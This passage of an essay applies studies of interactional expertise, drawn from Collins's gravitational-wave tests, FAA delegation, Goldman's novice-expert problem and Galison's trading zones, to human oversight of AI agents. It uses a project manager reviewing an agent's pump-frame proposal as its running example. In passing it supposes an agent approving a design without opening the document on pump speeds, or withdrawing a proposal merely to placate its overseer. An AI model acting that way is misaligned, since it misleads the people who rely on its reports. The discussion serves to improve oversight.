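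This question affects whom the project manager asks for help. She might choose between a colleague who has spent years listening to vibration engineers and a structural engineer who has never worked on rotating machinery. The later test provides a little evidence about this choice.

### The 2015 test

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, Collins spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including sociologists. He then drifted away from the field, and in the three or four years before 2015 he went to no more than about one of their meetings a year. To see whether his fluency had faded, he took a harder test and had other people take it too.

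Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One asked whether a single detector could measure the direction and distance of a continuous signal. Another asked how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. The questions required explanation but no calculation.

Nine people answered. Three were specialists in gravitational waves, and three were astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, whom Collins calls "savvy physicists". Two were "savvy social scientists" who knew about his work on gravitational waves and about tests of this kind, and the ninth was Collins himself. Together they gave 72 answers, which the markers received in random order so that they could not easily follow one person's style from question to question.

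Markers gave four points to an answer if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, three if the writer seemed to understand it, two if the answer was unconvincing and one if the writer did not know the subject. Total scores for eight answers could therefore range from 8 to 32, and a person whose answers were all unconvincing would score 16.

The markers were four other specialists, two savvy social scientists, two social scientists without that background, and Collins. He later asked two physicists, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers too. Both came from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. The table gives the average total that each group awarded, with the number of markers in brackets. The bottom row, calculated from Collins's figures, is the specialists' total minus the mean of the totals for the astronomers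 and the savvy social scientists.

| Who answered | Marked by specialists (4) | Marked by Collins (1) | Marked by savvy social scientists (2) | Marked by physicists from elsewhere (2) | Marked by other social scientists (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (3) | 27 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Astronomers (3) | 19 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
| Savvy social scientists (2) | 17 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
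| Specialists' lead over astronomers and savvy social scientists | 9 | 11 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |

It is best to treat this as two experiments, one on answering and one on marking.

In the first column, which covers answering, the specialists gave Collins 25, close to the 27 they gave each other and well ahead of the astronomers' 19. The astronomers did only slightly better than the savvy social scientists, and both groups averaged just above "unconvincing" per answer. This is surprising, because the astronomers were physicists who worked down the corridor from the specialists. The best of them told Collins he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review and policy committees, and popular articles, with some help on the noise questions from his own experimental work. So even with a physicist's training, a good deal of reading and some listening had not prepared him to answer as well as ten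 years of intensive conversation had prepared Collins.

The rest of the table covers marking, and the bottom row shows how many points each group of markers put between the specialists and people who knew less. Specialist markers separated the two by 9 points. Social scientists with no background in the field separated them by only 1, so they could barely tell them apart. Collins comments that the public are very easy to fool.

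The savvy social scientists had a lead of 5.5. They gave the specialists 27, exactly what the specialists gave each other, but they gave the astronomers 23, four points more than the specialists did. They could recognise good answers but were too generous to plausible ones. An overseer who marked like this would rarely hold up good work, but she would approve quite a lot of proposals that only sounded right.

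The savvy markers may still have been better at marking than the savvy social scientists who took the test were at answering. Those social scientists scored only 17, but the markers could see a fair part of the difference between specialists and everyone else. If a larger test confirmed this, it would be good news for overseers, who need to recognise a sound answer far more often than they need to write one.

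The physicists from other fields separated the groups by an average of only 4 points, one by 7 and the other by half a point. These figures don't clearly show that a physicist from another field marks better than a social scientist who has picked up some of the specialists' language, which counts a little against the argument of the reviewer in Physics World. But he was writing about refereeing technical papers, where a physicist could check the mathematics and the handling of data, whereas these two had only short answers in words, with nothing of that kind to check.

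Collins had the widest gap, at 11 points, but this does not mean he marked better than the specialists. He marked everyone except himself harshly. Compared with the specialists' marks, he gave the specialists 4 points less and each of the other groups 6 points less, which is why his gap is wider. The two physicists from elsewhere differed by 6.5 points, so one man's result on one occasion is weak evidence.

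The same warning applies to every column. Nine people answered and eleven marked, and most groups had two or three members. Collins designed the test, took it, marked it and interpreted the results. He marked his own answers four months later, when he recognised only two of them, and gave himself 28, the highest total in the table. He admits this was two or three points too generous and says people are bound to think their own answers are right.

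There was no independent answer key either, so the bottom row shows only whether markers preferred the specialists' answers. If the specialists had all shared a mistake, a marker who spotted it would have scored worse. An overseer also usually sees one proposal at a time, while these markers had 72 answers to compare.

### Games with machines and lay judges

The weak performance of markers without a background in the field also matters for recent imitation games with AI systems, because some researchers deliberately choose judges who lack expertise. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment at the University of Canterbury with 37 games in which a computer imitated a human and 37 in which a man imitated a woman. The researchers kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the games with a computer, and people with expertise in psychology out of the others. They were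 following Turing, who wrote in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

This makes sense if the question is whether a machine can seem human to an ordinary person. Collins's game needs specialist judges, because it tests whether someone can talk like a specialist to specialists. The two ordinary social scientists who judged for him gave every group between 17 and 20 points and would have passed practically anyone. If an AI agent convinced the project manager, an accountant, that she was talking to a vibration engineer, that wouldn't show it could convince another vibration engineer.

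### When the fluent outsider is wrong

Collins made the most instructive mistake in the 2015 test when he marked the specialists' answers to the second question. It asked which sources of noise the Einstein Telescope, a proposed gravitational-wave detector, would reduce by sitting underground and which it would reduce by using very cold components. Collins thought the specialists had got this wrong and that he had got it right.

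The disagreement was about gravity gradients. A detector's mirrors respond to tiny forces, including changes in the gravitational pull of any mass moving nearby. Collins believed that the main source of these changes was the air, whose density varies with the wind, so a detector would need to be only a little way underground to escape the problem. The physicists had since found that the air had little effect. The serious disturbance came from minute ripples that seismic noise causes in the earth's surface, and avoiding those means going much deeper.

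Collins discovered this only after many inquiries. He had understood the physicists correctly, and his account had been right about ten years earlier, when he was spending his time with them, but they had changed their view while he was away. He found a review article from 2000 that blamed tides and weather and another from 2011 that blamed seismic surface waves.

Something similar could easily happen to the project manager. Suppose she spent two years among vibration engineers a decade ago, when frames like this one tended to crack at the welds, and fabricators have since solved the problem with a different joint. The agent proposes the frame, and she rejects it because of the cracks. Her objection is specific, technical and phrased in the engineers' own language. To her colleagues it would look just like the question Collins put to Barish about power recycling, and she would feel equally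 sure of it. The company would lose the five weeks and the money that the frame would have saved.

The agent might not be much help in correcting her. If it gives way because she is the overseer, nobody finds out that she was wrong. If it argues that the joint has changed, she can't tell from her knowledge of the old joint whether this is new information or a clever excuse.

The same outdated belief could also lead an overseer to approve something she should stop. Collins thought that a shallow site would deal with gravity gradients, so he would presumably have seen nothing wrong with a proposal for a detector just below the surface. This is probably the more dangerous error, because a mistaken objection starts an argument in which someone may correct her, while a mistaken approval may go unnoticed until the machine is running.

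Collins's answers also gave worryingly little sign of the problem. The specialists still gave him 25 points, only two fewer than they gave each other, and he believes this score understates his decline. The decline showed more clearly when he marked other people. He traced two of his misjudgements of the physicists to his loss of contact and another to carelessness. He estimates that he would have given the physicists an average of about 25 instead of 23 if he had kept up with the field, and that careful marking would have added another point. These are one man's estimates of his own decline, but they suggest a company could test its overseers with questions every year and still pass someone whose objections were out of date.

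Collins also noticed weak spots in his knowledge of low-frequency signals, and he felt the loss most when judging how seriously to take the people involved. He thought a short conversation could have repaired any of the technical gaps, but it was hard to know he needed one. He looked into gravity gradients because the physicists' answers disagreed with his own and he thought theirs were wrong. A working engineer could give the project manager a similar prompt by occasionally reviewing some of the proposals she had rejected and some she had approved.

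## Field studies of fluent outsiders who question, manage and review

Unlike players in an imitation game, who answer other people's questions, an overseer has to come up with her own, often while dealing with someone who knows far more than she does. Field studies give some idea of how well outsiders do this, but most follow a single person or group and have no comparison group.

### What fluency cost Collins

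Collins first met gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, when they were arguing about whether Joseph Weber had detected the waves with metal bars at room temperature. The dispute made up about a quarter of his doctoral project. He travelled between laboratories in Britain and America and conducted eight interviews that year, then another 14 in Europe and America in 1975 and 1976. The early interviews gave him enough for a paper that made his career, but he says he became much more deeply involved in the field in the mid-1990s. For about ten years after that, he went to nearly every conference and workshop, often taking more than six flights a year, and talked physics with the physicists over coffee, lunch and dinner.

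Collins and Evans recall that he did not have the kind of technical conversation that physicists had with each other until towards the end of the 1990s. Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, summarises the usual path as a progression from interview to discussion to conversation, by the end of which practitioners will even accept criticism from the learner. On this scale, a project manager who had held 22 long interviews with vibration engineers would still be at the first stage, though her company would probably think it had been generous in allowing her that many.

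Collins and Evans also give examples of longer and shorter immersion. Blind people spend a lifetime surrounded by the talk of the sighted, chronically ill people may spend a good part of their lives among doctors, and ordinary fieldworkers get one or two years. Collins and Evans don't say how fluent a person becomes in each case, and nobody seems to have measured fluency against hours of conversation. Collins's ten years are only one person's experience, and he was also studying the physicists as a sociologist, so someone who only wanted to learn the physics might be quicker.

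His knowledge was also narrow. He thought he could make reasonable technical judgements, but he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. By September 2015, when the physicists detected their first signal, he had forgotten much of what he knew about how the instruments worked. He could still write a book about the detection because it dealt mainly with how physicists confirm a signal after it leaves the detector, which he had studied closely for an earlier book. He says the loss would have caused him more trouble if he had been writing about the detectors. His fluency was therefore uneven even within one small branch of physics. The project manager might similarly learn to talk about pump supports and still be unable to follow the agent's next proposal if it concerns the seals.

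### The argument with Barish

Collins used his fluency in his argument with Barry Barish in 2000. LIGO's detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms and compare the light that returns. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so the same wave moves the mirrors of a four-kilometre arm a hundred times as far as those of a 40-metre arm.

Barish's case relied on that factor of a hundred. The 40-metre prototype had already reached a sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. If the large detectors did no worse, the extra length would take them to their design figure, which Collins gives as 10⁻²¹. Barish said the remaining work was engineering. He accepted that the prototype's noise might be out by a factor of two, "but nothing that is a factor of 20".

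Extra length is enough only if the large detectors have the same noise as the prototype. Collins's question about power recycling, which sends light that would otherwise escape back into the instrument, had already shown that the two would run differently. He then asked why LIGO would need power recycling if extra length was enough. Barish explained that the large detectors needed more light to overcome shot noise, which arises because light arrives as separate photons. In saying this, Barish accepted that LIGO was more than a longer copy of the prototype, and he agreed that the change might add new noise.

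None of Collins's questions required mathematics. A project manager with no fluency could ask an agent how the thing it tested differs from the thing it plans to build, but she might get sixty differences back, from the paint to the water temperature. Collins knew which difference to ask about and knew enough to follow up when the first answer didn't settle the matter.

Barish dismissed any extra noise as technical and added that the prototype team had not been very good at dealing with it. Collins replied that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had claimed that unexpected noise appeared every time the configuration changed. Barish said that this noise was technical too. The argument now depended on whether hard work would be enough to remove noise that nobody had yet seen. Collins could not settle it, because he could only cite one physicist against another.

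In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins remembers the first version of LIGO starting to work "in the face of what seemed impossible odds". Its success fits Barish's view that engineering would be enough, but doesn't show whether the additional prototype research that the disaffected LIGO scientist Bob Spero had wanted would have saved time or money.

A question like the one about power recycling could still be very useful to an overseer, because it helps her decide which check to pay for. If the project manager learned that the small pump had run at only one speed, she could pay for another week of testing at a range of speeds before approving the frame.

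She could also ask the experts to reconsider how they present their doubts. Even in the imagined case where gravitational waves cause cancer, Collins and Evans would not expect the physicists to change their minds about whether there was a strong source. But a fluent outsider might prompt them to tell decision-makers that a doubt too small to justify more research in pure physics was large enough to justify caution when people might die.

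Collins later tried to work out certain principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself from his knowledge of physics, disagreed with the physicists and got into another heated argument. He and Evans now call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided". The difference may be that against Barish, Collins was repeating a doubt he had heard from Spero, who knew the work, whereas he built the data-analysis argument himself, with no experience of analysing data that could have helped him spot a mistake. Two episodes in one man's career can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the project manager should press harder on an objection she has heard from a vibration engineer than on one she has worked out on her own.

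### Managers and peer reviewers

Unlike Collins, managers have to act on what they understand. Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, wrote a paper with Collins in 2007 about the expertise that such managers use. Collins and Evans cite it for the view that interactional expertise is a principal resource for anyone managing a technical project. Managers can choose which of two designs to fund or judge whether a schedule is believable, but they depend on specialists for the designs and the measurements.

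Managers may also have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which is expertise from one field applied indirectly in another. Sanders and Barish had both worked in particle physics before they came to LIGO. A physicist who has built one kind of detector knows how often prototypes fall short and how long the last tenth of a job can take, even if the next detector is completely different.

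Collins and Evans are unsure whether technical managers are fluent outsiders or contributory experts who use referred expertise. The distinction matters a good deal for anyone who wants to use LIGO as a model for overseeing AI agents, though Collins and Evans say it doesn't matter very much. If Sanders did well because he could talk to the specialists, an accountant who learned to talk to them might do well too, but she might not if his success depended on having been an experimental physicist. Our project manager has referred expertise from fifteen years of building projects. It might lead her to distrust a change that saves exactly as much time as the project is running late, but it would not lead her to think of resonance.

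Peer reviewers similarly decide whether a journal should publish a paper or a funder should pay for a project, usually without repeating the work. Collins and Evans argue that reviewers could not do this without interactional expertise. That seems right, but it shows only that fluency is necessary, and most reviewers also practise a neighbouring specialty. Reviewing does not guarantee fluency either. The astronomers did poorly in Collins's 2015 test, although at least one had read gravitational-wave papers for peer-review committees.

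### Activists and sheep farmers

The sociologist Steven Epstein's 1996 book *Impure Science* describes American AIDS activists, outsiders with much more at stake. They taught themselves the language of virology and clinical trials and argued with researchers about how to test new drugs. For example, they objected to trials that excluded patients who were taking other medicines, because many patients would not give those medicines up. The activists won changes to the design of trials and places on the committees that planned them. They still needed the trials to find out whether a drug worked, because argument could not settle that.

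Collins and Evans think interactional expertise played an important part in the activists' success, though they report that Epstein considers it less important. One reason for caution is that the activists also knew how patients behaved, and researchers needed patients to volunteer. A researcher might have given way because an objection was good, because the trial would otherwise have had too few participants, or both.

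The same difficulty will arise with overseers. If the project manager objects to the frame and the agent withdraws the proposal, she may have found a real fault, or the agent may have withdrawn it only because she can refuse to sign. A company that counted withdrawn proposals as proof of good oversight could not distinguish the two cases.

In another well-known case, the scientists were the outsiders. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how the scientists dealt with the farmers. In one trial, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists eventually abandoned the trial.

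The farmers were not fluent in radiation science, but Collins and Evans argue that they did not need to be, because they had contributory expertise in keeping sheep. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming "to absorb the expertise of the farmers", and they lacked it.

An agent's proposal could fail for the same sort of reason. The steel frame might pass every vibration test and still be a bad idea because it would stop the maintenance crew from getting a hoist over the pump. The project manager has spent fifteen years among people who raise such problems, so she can judge that part of the proposal at least as well as a vibration engineer can. If the agent lacks the site's practice language, she may need to recognize the crew's brief remark about the hoist as a serious objection and make sure the agent's next design addresses it.

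### Regulators who assess the engineers

The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but its staff cannot become fluent in every technology on board. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, an early version of the article *Trust and technology*, Downer (2009) argues that the FAA therefore quietly assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft themselves.

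His main example is a test that looks simple, in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a jet engine running at high speed. The FAA can't destroy an unlimited number of engines, so it tries to make each test reproduce the worst possible collision. It specifies 200 knots, about the speed of an airliner at take-off and landing. Critics say the test should use 250 knots, because airliners may fly that fast below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a 250-knot test would be less severe, because at 200 knots a fan blade takes the biggest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubts that anyone has proved this.

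An overseer who relied on common sense would almost certainly side with the critics, since a faster bird ought to do more damage. She might be wrong, and to find out she would need to understand the fracture mechanics of that particular fan blade, which specialists also dispute. Bird speed is only one of the test's settings, and other parts of the aircraft have their own tests.

The FAA therefore appoints "designated engineering representatives" to act on its behalf. These engineers work for the manufacturer, usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and check that the aircraft they are helping to build meets the regulations. The manufacturer usually nominates them and mostly pays them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them. In 1980 there were about three designees for every member of the FAA's certification staff. By 1992 there were 11, and more than 30 for some of the most complex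 systems.

The FAA is supposed to keep the most important tasks for itself, such as setting standards, designing tests and deciding whether an aircraft has passed, but it has had to delegate some of them. Downer cites a 1989 internal review, which found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. Its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or to check that the system met them. The FAA relied most on the manufacturer's engineers where the technology was newest. Branches that dealt with advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of their test plans, while those that dealt with the aircraft's structure, where there was less innovation, delegated the least.

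This arrangement has coexisted with a good safety record. Investigators identified the causes of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991, and attributed only 12.5 percent to the aircraft's design or systems. But those figures are old and don't isolate the effect of delegation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees had created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers.

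One engineer told Downer that the best way to tell people who can do the work from those who only "talk a good game" is to ask their peers. A company could copy this by appointing engineers to work alongside the agent every day and asking them how far they trust it on pump supports. The project manager would then be judging the engineers, which she has probably learned to do in fifteen years of dealing with contractors. This approach would not help much if the engineers had stopped checking the agent's work because it was nearly always right.

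### Knowing what to ignore

When engineers judge their peers in this way, they are using domain discrimination, which Collins illustrates with Weber's later career.

In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that, according to his new theory, metal bars were sensitive enough to make the far more expensive LIGO detectors a waste of money. Physicists had given the theory some attention because Weber had earned their respect, and by then they had no difficulty judging it. Politicians had no way to judge it directly, and Collins argues that in a democracy they have to rely on the mainstream scientific institutions.

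Four years later Weber published his paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked scientists throughout the field what they thought of it and found that only he had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so far that they treated it as a "non-paper". Collins says that to an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel-prize-winning contribution. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues, who included the founder of the physics preprint server arXiv, checked the paper against the server's automated screening, and it passed without trouble. This is unsurprising, because the specialists were going by Weber's reputation, which the text would not have revealed.

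*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a small survey from a 2014 study that shows what such judgements involve. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that detectors like LIGO, whose light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves properly. One of them praised the clear text, equations and figures and remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it further.

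The physicists gave seven reasons between them. Some had never heard of the journal or the author, or had never come across this article or anything similar by him. These are good reasons from a specialist, who would expect to have heard of anyone important. They would be useless to the project manager, because he has never heard of any journal on vibration, including the good ones.

Two other reasons were that the author had achieved little in science and that the journal's authors mostly cited each other. She could look up both, but Collins and Thorne point out that nobody could say how much mutual citation is too much, and they admit that their own paper cites Collins rather often. The remaining two were subtle features of the author's style and that the paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity, a debate that physicists consider long over. Collins added an eighth reason, that the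 physicists had been trained to direct their attention elsewhere before they saw the paper.

The physicists knew that none of these reasons shows the paper is wrong, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". But hardly anyone reads or cites most published papers, and a physicist who gave every one of them a fair hearing would have no time left for research. People use domain discrimination to judge what specialists will take seriously, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to what is true.

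It is also hard to keep. After the detection in September 2015, Collins went through 104 emails he had saved from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He guesses he would have known 40 a few years earlier. When he told one physicist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know that person, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take the argument. He says it takes years to get to know the competence and biases of a whole community.

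An overseer may not need this ability herself if she can ask someone who has it. If the agent cites twelve papers in support of its steel frame, the project manager could send the list to a vibration engineer and ask which ones are worth reading. That might take ten minutes, much less than checking the calculation. It is less clear whether a language model could answer the same question, because so much of what specialists think of each other never appears in print.

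### Choosing between experts without being one

Sometimes an overseer has nobody to ask. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and must choose between them without the time or means to become an expert. Another expert could judge their claims against her own opinions, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind.

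Goldman thought that a novice could sometimes do better, and compared her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two witnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. He discussed five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, and some of this evidence loses its value when the expert is an AI agent.

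A novice can't check the technical premises of an argument, but she can notice whether one expert has an answer to the other's objections. A quick, confident answer is weak evidence that a person knows the subject, and weaker still when it comes from an agent that can write a confident answer to almost anything. The project manager can still check whether a specific objection gets a specific answer, but somebody has to think of the objection, as Spero and Collins did for LIGO.

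Agreement is useful only if the second opinion is at least partly independent of the first. Suppose that the agent has called the frame safe and that a second checker agrees. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the frame is safe should go up by this factor:

(chance that the checker agrees if the frame is safe) ÷ (chance that the checker agrees if it is unsafe)

Both chances apply after the agent has called the frame safe. If the checker would agree 90 percent of the time when the agent is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong, the checker's agreement triples the odds that the agent is right. If the checker always repeats what the agent has said, both chances are 100 percent and the factor is one, so even ten such checkers would leave the odds unchanged.

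Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that this holds in general and thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Exceptions do seem possible. An engineer who accepts the agent's stress calculations without checking them may have good reasons, after a year of working with it, to think they are reliable. Her agreement would then be some evidence, even though she never disagrees. A second copy of the same model offers no such evidence. It may catch a chance slip by the first copy, but if the first left out the pump's range of speeds because of how the developer trained it, the second probably will too.

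An overseer can also learn less from an agent's credentials than from an engineer's. An engineer who passes a licensing examination has usually spent years working under other engineers, and has probably picked up the habit of asking about speed even if the examination didn't cover it. An agent with the same mark has shown only that it can answer that kind of question. Interests are somewhat easier to look into. The agent has no salary to protect, but its developer has a product to sell, and the project manager's own company may have instructed it to save time and money, which is what the frame does.

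Track records hold up best as evidence. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the predicted day. An agent's record can be better than a person's in one respect. The company could give the agent two hundred old projects, withhold the known results and see which designs it would have approved, a test few consultants would accept. But the cases have to resemble the one at hand, and a good record may be of little use to her once the developer has replaced the model. The record of an agent that has been in use for two years also can't include slower failures, such as a frame that takes eight years to crack.

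Collins is more pessimistic than Goldman about all such evidence. He told Physics Today that judging experts is a social skill that is unreliable without local knowledge. For example, a novice would need some knowledge of pump supports to decide which two hundred projects were similar enough to count.

The juror's question about whether the witness was there may be the most useful one to ask about an agent. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Companies can have their agents log the files they open and the programs they run. The project manager can't judge the stress calculation, but she could look through the log and find that the agent never opened the document that gives the pump's range of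 operating speeds. She would not need to understand resonance to see that the agent had approved the frame without that information. She would only need to think of looking for that document, which she would be much more likely to do if she had spent time listening to people who worry about speed.

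## Historical studies of trading zones and their contact languages

Many people work with experts in another field without ever becoming fluent in it. In the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers built working radar together despite understanding the equipment very differently. In his histories of physics, Peter Galison tries to explain how such people manage. His work also gives some idea of what an overseer could get from an agent without being fluent in its field, and what she would probably miss.

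### Why physics did not fall apart

Galison divided twentieth-century physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each group had its own journals and conferences, and hardly anyone after Enrico Fermi did important work in both theory and experiment. The groups also accepted claims for different reasons. An experimenter might believe in an effect because it persisted when she changed the sample and the temperature, while a theorist might believe in a particle because leaving it out of the equations produced probabilities that made no sense.

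These differences were a problem for Galison because he was trying to get away from Thomas Kuhn's idea of incommensurability. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had argued that a scientific revolution changes a community's concepts so deeply that nobody can fully translate the old theory into the new one. Newton and Einstein both wrote about mass, for example, but Kuhn thought they meant different things by it. Galison doubted that physics had ever broken so completely with its past. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before, and he thought this sort of continuity sustained physics through the change.

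But Kuhn had identified scientific communities by their shared beliefs about what exists, how to find out about it and what laws it obeys. By those criteria, theorists and experimenters were separate communities even when they worked in the same building. Galison had wanted to show how physicists could communicate across a scientific revolution, but now he couldn't explain how theorists and experimenters communicated with each other. He later wrote that he had hoped for a picture of science as strong as a stone wall and got one made of "fragile, delaminating plywood".

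Galison came to think it was a mistake to treat each theory as a complete language, like French or German, that someone has to translate as a whole. Linguists who studied pidgins had described people who communicated with much less than a full language, and a book on Police Motu gave him the example he needed.

Police Motu began as the simplified speech the Motu used to trade pots and sea products for game. Linguists call such speech foreigner talk, and the linguist William Foley suggests that at this stage it was not yet a separate language. The colonial police who adopted it often were not native speakers of Motu, and they elaborated it because they needed it for much more than trade. The men they arrested, who were often important people in their villages, took Police Motu home. Eventually people used it in radio programmes.

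Pidgin speakers typically use a fixed word order and drop subordinate clauses. Losing those clauses could be serious in a technical language, because people use them to state many conditions, such as "unless the speed varies".

Galison found something similar in a pair of textbooks on quantum field theory that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in the 1960s. They wrote the first volume largely for experimenters. It teaches rules for using Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of particle processes that each stand for part of a calculation. To find out how likely a process is, the reader draws the diagrams, uses the rules to turn them into a mathematical expression, and evaluates it. The second volume, for theorists, contains the proofs and covers the regions where ordinary Feynman diagrams do not work.

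The same symbol stands for the state of a single particle in the first volume and for an operation that can create or destroy particles at any point in space and time in the second. Readers of either volume can still calculate how a photon recoils from an electron and agree on the result. Some calculations in the experimenters' volume are more elaborate than the theorists' proofs, so it is not the easier of the two. But someone who has learned only the rules has no good way to tell where they stop applying.

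### What the radar builders left out

The Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in late 1940 to develop radar around a British device that generated microwaves. By the end of the war it employed 3,900 people. Its first managers organised staff by the parts of a radar set instead of following the usual division between physicists and engineers. An electrical engineer sat beside a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, and a former sound recordist from the film studio MGM worked on the display with two physicists.

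In an ordinary radio circuit, an engineer can treat each component as a box with a known effect on voltage and current. This method did not work for radar, because microwave wavelengths are about as long as the components, and the energy would escape from wires and resistors as radiation. The builders sent the microwaves through hollow metal pipes (waveguides), for which the engineers had no rules.

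The physicists had Maxwell's equations, which describe all electric and magnetic fields and were in principle enough. But solving them for a pipe with a gap in it or a piece of metal sticking into it was extremely hard, and an engineer would have had to start again for every new shape. The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger led the attempt to find a more usable method.

He began with the kind of abstract mathematical treatment that physicists preferred. As he absorbed more of the engineers' way of working, he adopted one of their old techniques, the equivalent circuit. An engineer who wants to know how a loudspeaker will affect an amplifier can replace the loudspeaker in her calculation with a few ordinary electrical components that would respond to the amplifier in the same way. She then doesn't need to calculate the movement of the cone.

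Schwinger translated the field theory of waveguides into simple circuits. Close to a gap in the pipe, the field is too complicated to calculate fully. Further away, the engineer needs to know how the outgoing waves depend on the incoming ones. Schwinger worked out this relation from field theory, then found a simple circuit that had the same one. The engineer could put that circuit in her diagram and do the rest with algebra.

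The physicists gave up describing the field near the gap, along with most of the theory they had used to deal with it. The engineers gave up the familiar meanings of voltage, current and resistance, which did not hold at microwave frequencies. The physicists contributed numbers that nobody could have found with ordinary circuit theory, and the engineers contributed a method for joining many parts into a working whole. Galison insists that this was not translation, because the newly calculated quantities and the newly built pieces of waveguide had not been part of either group's earlier practice.

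An equivalent circuit is reliable only under the conditions for which it was derived. If a designer changes the frequency or puts a second obstacle too close to the first, the circuit may no longer match the waveguide, and the diagram won't show the mismatch. The Rad Lab's engineers could catch some of these errors by building the part and measuring it, or by asking the lab's physicists what the circuit left out.

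### Setting two clocks

Galison's second case is a procedure that physicists, map-makers and philosophers all used. In 1898 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré used the example of two telegraph operators to explain what it means for distant events to happen at the same time.

Operator A sends a signal to operator B, who returns it at once. If the round trip takes 2T, they assume that the signal takes T in each direction. A then sends another signal at exactly noon, and B sets his clock to noon plus T when he receives it. In Galison's example, the round trip takes two millionths of a second, so B sets his clock to one millionth of a second past noon.

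French military geographers synchronised distant clocks by telegraph every day to measure longitude, correcting for the time the signal took to travel. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, or about 460 metres a second at the equator. If a signal took 0.2 seconds to go out and back, a geographer who set his clock by it and ignored the delay would have a clock 0.1 seconds slow and would place himself about 46 metres from his true position. Poincaré worked with the Paris Bureau of Longitude, which was trying to synchronise clocks to within a few thousandths of a second.

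The procedure depends on the assumption that the signal takes equally long in both directions. If it took 0.13 seconds to reach B and 0.07 seconds to return, the round trip would still be 0.2 seconds. B would still set his clock to 0.1 seconds past noon, so the clock would be 0.03 seconds slow and the map would be wrong by about 14 metres. Repeating the procedure would not reveal the error.

To a geographer, unequal delays in a cable are a source of error. Einstein, writing about light in empty space in 1905, made it part of his definition of simultaneity that light takes equal times in both directions. There was then no further fact about simultaneity that the clocks could fail to match. As a philosopher, Poincaré was interested in how much our idea of time depends on such choices. They could all follow the same steps to synchronize clocks without agreeing on what the steps achieved. Galison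 doesn't assign the procedure to any one field, and compares it to Times Square, which is no more on Broadway than on Seventh Avenue.

The evidence about Poincaré is strong, since he was president of the Bureau of Longitude and also wrote about the procedure for physicists and philosophers. The evidence is more circumstantial for Einstein, who worked at the Swiss patent office when clockmakers were applying for many patents on synchronised railway clocks. Galison argues that these applications would have reached him or his colleagues.

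The clock case also differs from radar in that Poincaré knew what the assumption of equal times meant in all three fields, so he could notice if it caused trouble when he moved from one to another. This difference matters for oversight because people who know only their own side of an exchange can't notice such trouble by themselves.

### Agreeing on the exchange and little else

Galison calls what these people achieved incomplete coordination. If one person swaps a salt shaker for another's statuette, they have to agree that the exchange is fair, but they can disagree about whether the statuette is a sacred object or an ornament.

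He takes a more striking example from the anthropologist Michael Taussig, who worked in the Cauca Valley in Colombia. Some peasants there believed that a godparent who hid a banknote in his hand while a priest baptised a child could get the note baptised instead. They believed the note took the child's name and, if its owner called it by that name when he spent it, would return to him with other notes. The landowners thought of money as something neutral to save and invest. Yet a peasant could buy eggs in a landowner's shop without either of them noticing a problem.

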